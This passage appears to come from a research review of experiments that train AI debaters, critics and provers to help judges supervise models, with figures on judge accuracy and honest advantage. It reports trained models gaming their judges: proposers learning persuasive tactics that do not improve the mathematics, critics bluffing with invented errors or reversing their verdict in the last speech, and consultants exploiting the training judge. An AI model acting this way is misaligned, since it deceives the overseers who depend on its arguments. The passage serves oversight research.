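Most of the experiments described so far had finished models debate each other. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, and training could shift the honest side's advantage in either direction. A debater rewarded for winning gets better at defending both correct and incorrect answers, so the advantage grows only if training improves the defence of correct answers more.

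### Debaters trained on assigned sides

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an early attempt to train versions of Claude 2 to argue about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's. Its reward was the judge's score for its answer minus the score for its opponent's, so training the debaters did not require an answer key. In parallel, Radhakrishnan trained the judge to predict the correct answers.

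Debaters from later in training had higher Elo ratings, but the judge was not clearly more accurate with stronger debaters. Its accuracy in self-play debates rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps, which raises the honest side's advantage from 174 to 217 Elo points. This gain came from training the judge, since successive versions of the judge were compared on the same pool of debaters. A judge that saw only the questions and answers stayed at about 67% accuracy throughout.

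In earlier runs with an untrained judge, training the debater helped the dishonest side, because the debater learned a stock opening that the judge favoured and used it when arguing for wrong answers. Training the judge solved the problem, but a developer can do that only on questions with known answers.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), kept the judge fixed, so any change in its accuracy had to come from the debaters. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, tuned to predict human judges' verdicts. The debater was Llama 3 8B, a small open model, which first learned to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4-Turbo debaters.

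In the self-play stage that followed, the model wrote two versions of its speech at each turn, and the debate continued separately from each. Each version's score came from the judge's final confidence in the model's side. Training made the higher-scoring version more likely, with a stronger push when the scores were further apart.

The researchers then ran a tournament between copies of the model saved at different points in training. The copy trained only to imitate transcripts won 31% of the time, and the fully trained copy won 67%. Head to head, the fully trained copy won 82.5% of the time. In self-play on 433 new questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained copy (p < 10⁻⁶).

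A rough calculation suggests that the model gained about 290 rating points when defending correct answers and 250 when defending incorrect ones. An 82.5% win rate is a lead of about 270 points, and at the average judge accuracy of 77% across the checkpoints, 4 percentage points of accuracy are worth about 40 points of honest advantage. The 270 is probably too high, because the researchers decided each win on the judge's average confidence over both assignments of sides, which removes some of the luck in a single debate. But the honest side's advantage still appears to have grown much less than the model's overall skill.

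Sincerity can't account for the whole advantage, because the honest side also won most debates in which it argued against the model's own preference. Before self-play training, Arnesen and colleagues let the model choose a side, and it chose the wrong answer on about a third of the questions. Judges were right in 65.7% of debates on those questions and 82.5% on the rest, and in both groups they did better with more skilled debaters.

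Rebuttal seems to have contributed little. Judges were right 75% of the time when they read speeches from two consultants who never saw each other's arguments, compared with 77% for debate. Training increased the number of quoted words in the debater's speeches by 96%. The debater's gains also carried over to a different judge, an untrained GPT-4o, which ranked the checkpoints in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.98). Consultants trained without an opponent also became more persuasive, but they did not make the judge more accurate. The correlation between the two judges was only 0.51 for these consultants, so some of what they learned apparently worked only on the judge used in training.

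Julian Michael, a co-author of the Llama study, said in a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that this work had made supervisors more accurate, while the goal was to make the trained models more accurate. A debater that is assigned a side never learns which answer to give. Experiments in 2026 addressed this by letting the model write its own answer.

### A proposer and a critic trained together

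In the Google DeepMind experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained one model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, in two roles. The proposer wrote a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem, and the critic argued that it was wrong. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, gave eight verdicts on whether the final answer was correct. The proposer's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The judge stayed the same throughout training and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

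The researchers compared this with training the proposer on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and with training it on the true answers.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% | Held |
| True answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the true answers. The 2-point gain is small, and the researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider it more important that accuracy with the critic held after its peak. A developer without the answers would not know when to stop training, and could easily train the version without a critic past its peak.

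Without a critic, the proposer learned to write text that swayed the judge without improving the mathematics. One such tactic appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth declined steadily without a critic, but stayed stable for much longer with one. This correlation equals the proposer's advantage from being right when the number of solutions the judge accepts equals the number that are correct. The critic therefore mostly preserved the advantage, but there is no sign that it increased the advantage.

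The advantage can almost disappear when a model is trained without an opponent. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small model learned to win approval from a judge built on the same model. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, the judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. The judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards. The advantage from being right fell from 31 percentage points to 6.

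Kenton and colleagues found a possible reason why training can improve persuasiveness more than correctness. When they cut the training data to a fifth, the model trained on true answers did noticeably worse on new problems than on its training problems. The gap was much smaller for the reward from the judge. They suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on many problems, while mathematical skills are more specific to each problem. A tactic that exploits the judge could then raise the reward for wrong answers across the dataset.

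Some of their evidence does suggest an advantage for true answers, however. In one set of runs, they instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. Accuracy started much lower than in the ordinary runs but reached a similar peak during training, and the proposer came to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. The reward came only from the judge, and solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win than defending a deliberate mistake. The researchers consider this a mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive might not stop as readily as one that was prompted to.

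### What a steady win rate can hide

If a proposer wins 70% of its debates early in training and both roles then gain 150 rating points, it still wins 70%. The gain appears only when checkpoints from different times meet, as in this invented example of the proposer's win rate:

| | Early proposer | Late proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Early critic | 70% | 85% |
| Late critic | 50% | 70% |

The larger grid that Kenton and colleagues used to check for cycles shows roughly when each role stopped improving. Against a fixed critic, later proposers won more often until about 40% of the way through training. Against later critics, a fixed proposer won less often, but only for roughly the first quarter of training. Accuracy on new problems levelled off at about the same time as the proposer's win rate, which suggests that proposers got better at winning and at mathematics together in these runs.

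Even a full grid of win rates would not show whether the advantage from being right was growing, because each rate combines correct and wrong solutions, and separating them requires the answer key. Suppose half of the proposer's solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of those and 50% of the others. The proposer wins 70% of the debates. If training makes the critic better at attacking correct solutions and the proposer better at disguising wrong ones, the judge might accept 70% of each. The win rate would still be 70%, but the advantage from being right would have fallen from 40 percentage points to zero.

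### Critics that gain by attacking the truth

When the proposer's solution is correct, the critic is the dishonest debater. In the runs without word limits, the critic won almost every debate, so the dishonest side gained more on problems with correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues also report that accuracy collapsed during those runs. They think the critic had an advantage because it could read the solution before choosing its attack, while the proposer had to write something that would survive any attack.

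The training setup is designed to tolerate some lying by the critic, mostly without concern as long as correct solutions survive its attacks better than wrong ones, because a developer would keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the critic. By default, the critic was told to confirm correct solutions but rewarded only for attacks. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later, and it ended up behaving the same as a critic instructed to attack. Some of its criticisms identified real gaps in the reasoning. Others quibbled with the wording of the problem, and these seldom won a majority of the verdicts.

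The critic gained more from false attacks when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs, including invented errors, and the judge often believed them. Even so, the judge was more reliable with a critic than without one. The extra rebuttal brought the weakened judge's accuracy close to the normal judge's with a single critique, but it also made the proposer's replies more aggressive in tone.

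The researchers also tested whether a critic could learn to argue for the truth. They froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the true answers. A critic rewarded for labelling solutions correctly learned to do so, but one rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. The model could identify correct solutions but had trouble persuading the judge, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or changed its first assessment too rarely. The team didn't analyse the transcripts in detail, so the cause is uncertain. But this is a problem for debate in general, since the honest side must be able to convince the judge as well as identify the correct answer.

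In a 2026 research update that Kenton and colleagues cite as concurrent work, Wells, Velja and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on competition mathematics, with a much smaller model as the judge. Debate training made the proposer more accurate than training without a critic did, but less accurate than training on the true answers did. The critic, however, gained at the expense of the truth by learning to condemn solutions in strong language whether or not they were wrong. In one version, it first approved the solution, then turned against it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

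A proposer can keep improving under a judge that rejects most correct solutions, as long as the judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. If it accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, a correct solution is three times as likely to win, so the proposer gets more reward for being right. Wells and colleagues ran each condition with a single random seed and warn against comparing the methods on that basis. Their model also started close to the maximum score on its easier problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why the team capped the length of its reasoning. The two experiments differ in so many ways that it isn't clear how much of the judge's decline came from the lack of tight word limits.

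Critics that have not trained against a judge seem to do less damage. Those in *When does debate help a weak judge* did not make the judge reject correct answers more often. But they were allowed to agree with the proposer, so the difference may come from the rules of the debate as well as the training.

### Selecting the best arguments instead of training

Training runs are expensive and change both roles at once, so Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection instead, which let it vary the pressure on the proposer and the critic separately. The main experiment used 28 coding problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs that Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually failed. With up to 20 rebuttals to every critique, each problem took 52,500 calls to the model and cost about $500.

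Selection without a critic lowered accuracy on the coding problems but raised it by about 20 percentage points on the visual puzzles. Adding a critic made the proposer win less often and be right more often on both proofs and coding. A rebuttal from the proposer then raised accuracy on coding and puzzles but lowered it on proofs.

Selecting stronger critiques, however, made no measurable difference to the proposer's accuracy on average. The effect varied by problem. On five of the ten coding problems, the stronger critiques included a working counterexample, an input on which the program fails, and selecting them improved accuracy. On another problem, even the strongest critics couldn't find a counterexample, and selection made accuracy worse. Optimising the critic seems to improve accuracy when the critic can find decisive evidence, but otherwise selection can only favour attacks that sound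 better.

A follow-up comment on the study distinguishes two ways that using more critiques could help. Averaging the judge's scores over many critiques, which gives a steadier estimate of a solution's quality, had a large effect. Picking the critique that lowered the solution's score most had little effect, except on coding problems with a rebuttal.

This appears to conflict with preliminary runs at DeepMind, in which Kenton and colleagues found that training against a critic that never changed was no better than having no critic. They concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. One possible explanation is that selecting from up to 20 samples applies much less pressure than a full training run. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger critic might matter only after the proposer has learned to exploit an ordinary one. Selection also works on one problem at a time and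 can use only arguments that the model already produces, so it cannot reveal a tactic that spreads across problems during training. But the DeepMind team gives few details of its fixed-critic runs, and settling the question would take a direct comparison of fixed and trained critics.

### Prover-estimator debate under training

In prover-estimator debate, a prover splits a claim into parts and an estimator gives each part a probability. The theory behind this method does not show that training will find the honest strategy. Guan and Hou tested whether it does, using QuALITY questions and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

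The estimator was trained after every batch of debates to bring its probabilities closer to the verdicts of a stronger model, which checked the smallest claims. The prover was updated every fifth batch, with rewards for finding claims the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct answers. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy was around 60% and showed no clear upward trend. The average reward stayed mostly negative for the prover, which behaved almost the same as the original model. Larger models produced similarly erratic results.

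The training departed from the theory's assumptions in several ways:

- The estimator's probabilities did not become reliably accurate, and in a sample debate they stayed near 50% even though it could read the story.
- The prover's smaller claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, so the debate could not narrow down the disagreement.
- The verdicts on the smallest claims were noisy, which weakened the training signal for both models.
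- The prover never learned to take advantage of the estimator's mistakes, so the two models did not approach the best responses that the theory requires.

Guan and Hou say the failures are structural and do not refute the theory. The evidence for a structural cause is weak, because the models were small, the debates were shallow and the largest model trained for only 120 iterations. Guan and Hou also did not test for obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol was designed to solve. Since the prover hardly changed, the experiment can't show whether training favours honest or dishonest provers. They propose getting reliable verdicts on the smallest claims first, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and only then training the two models together.
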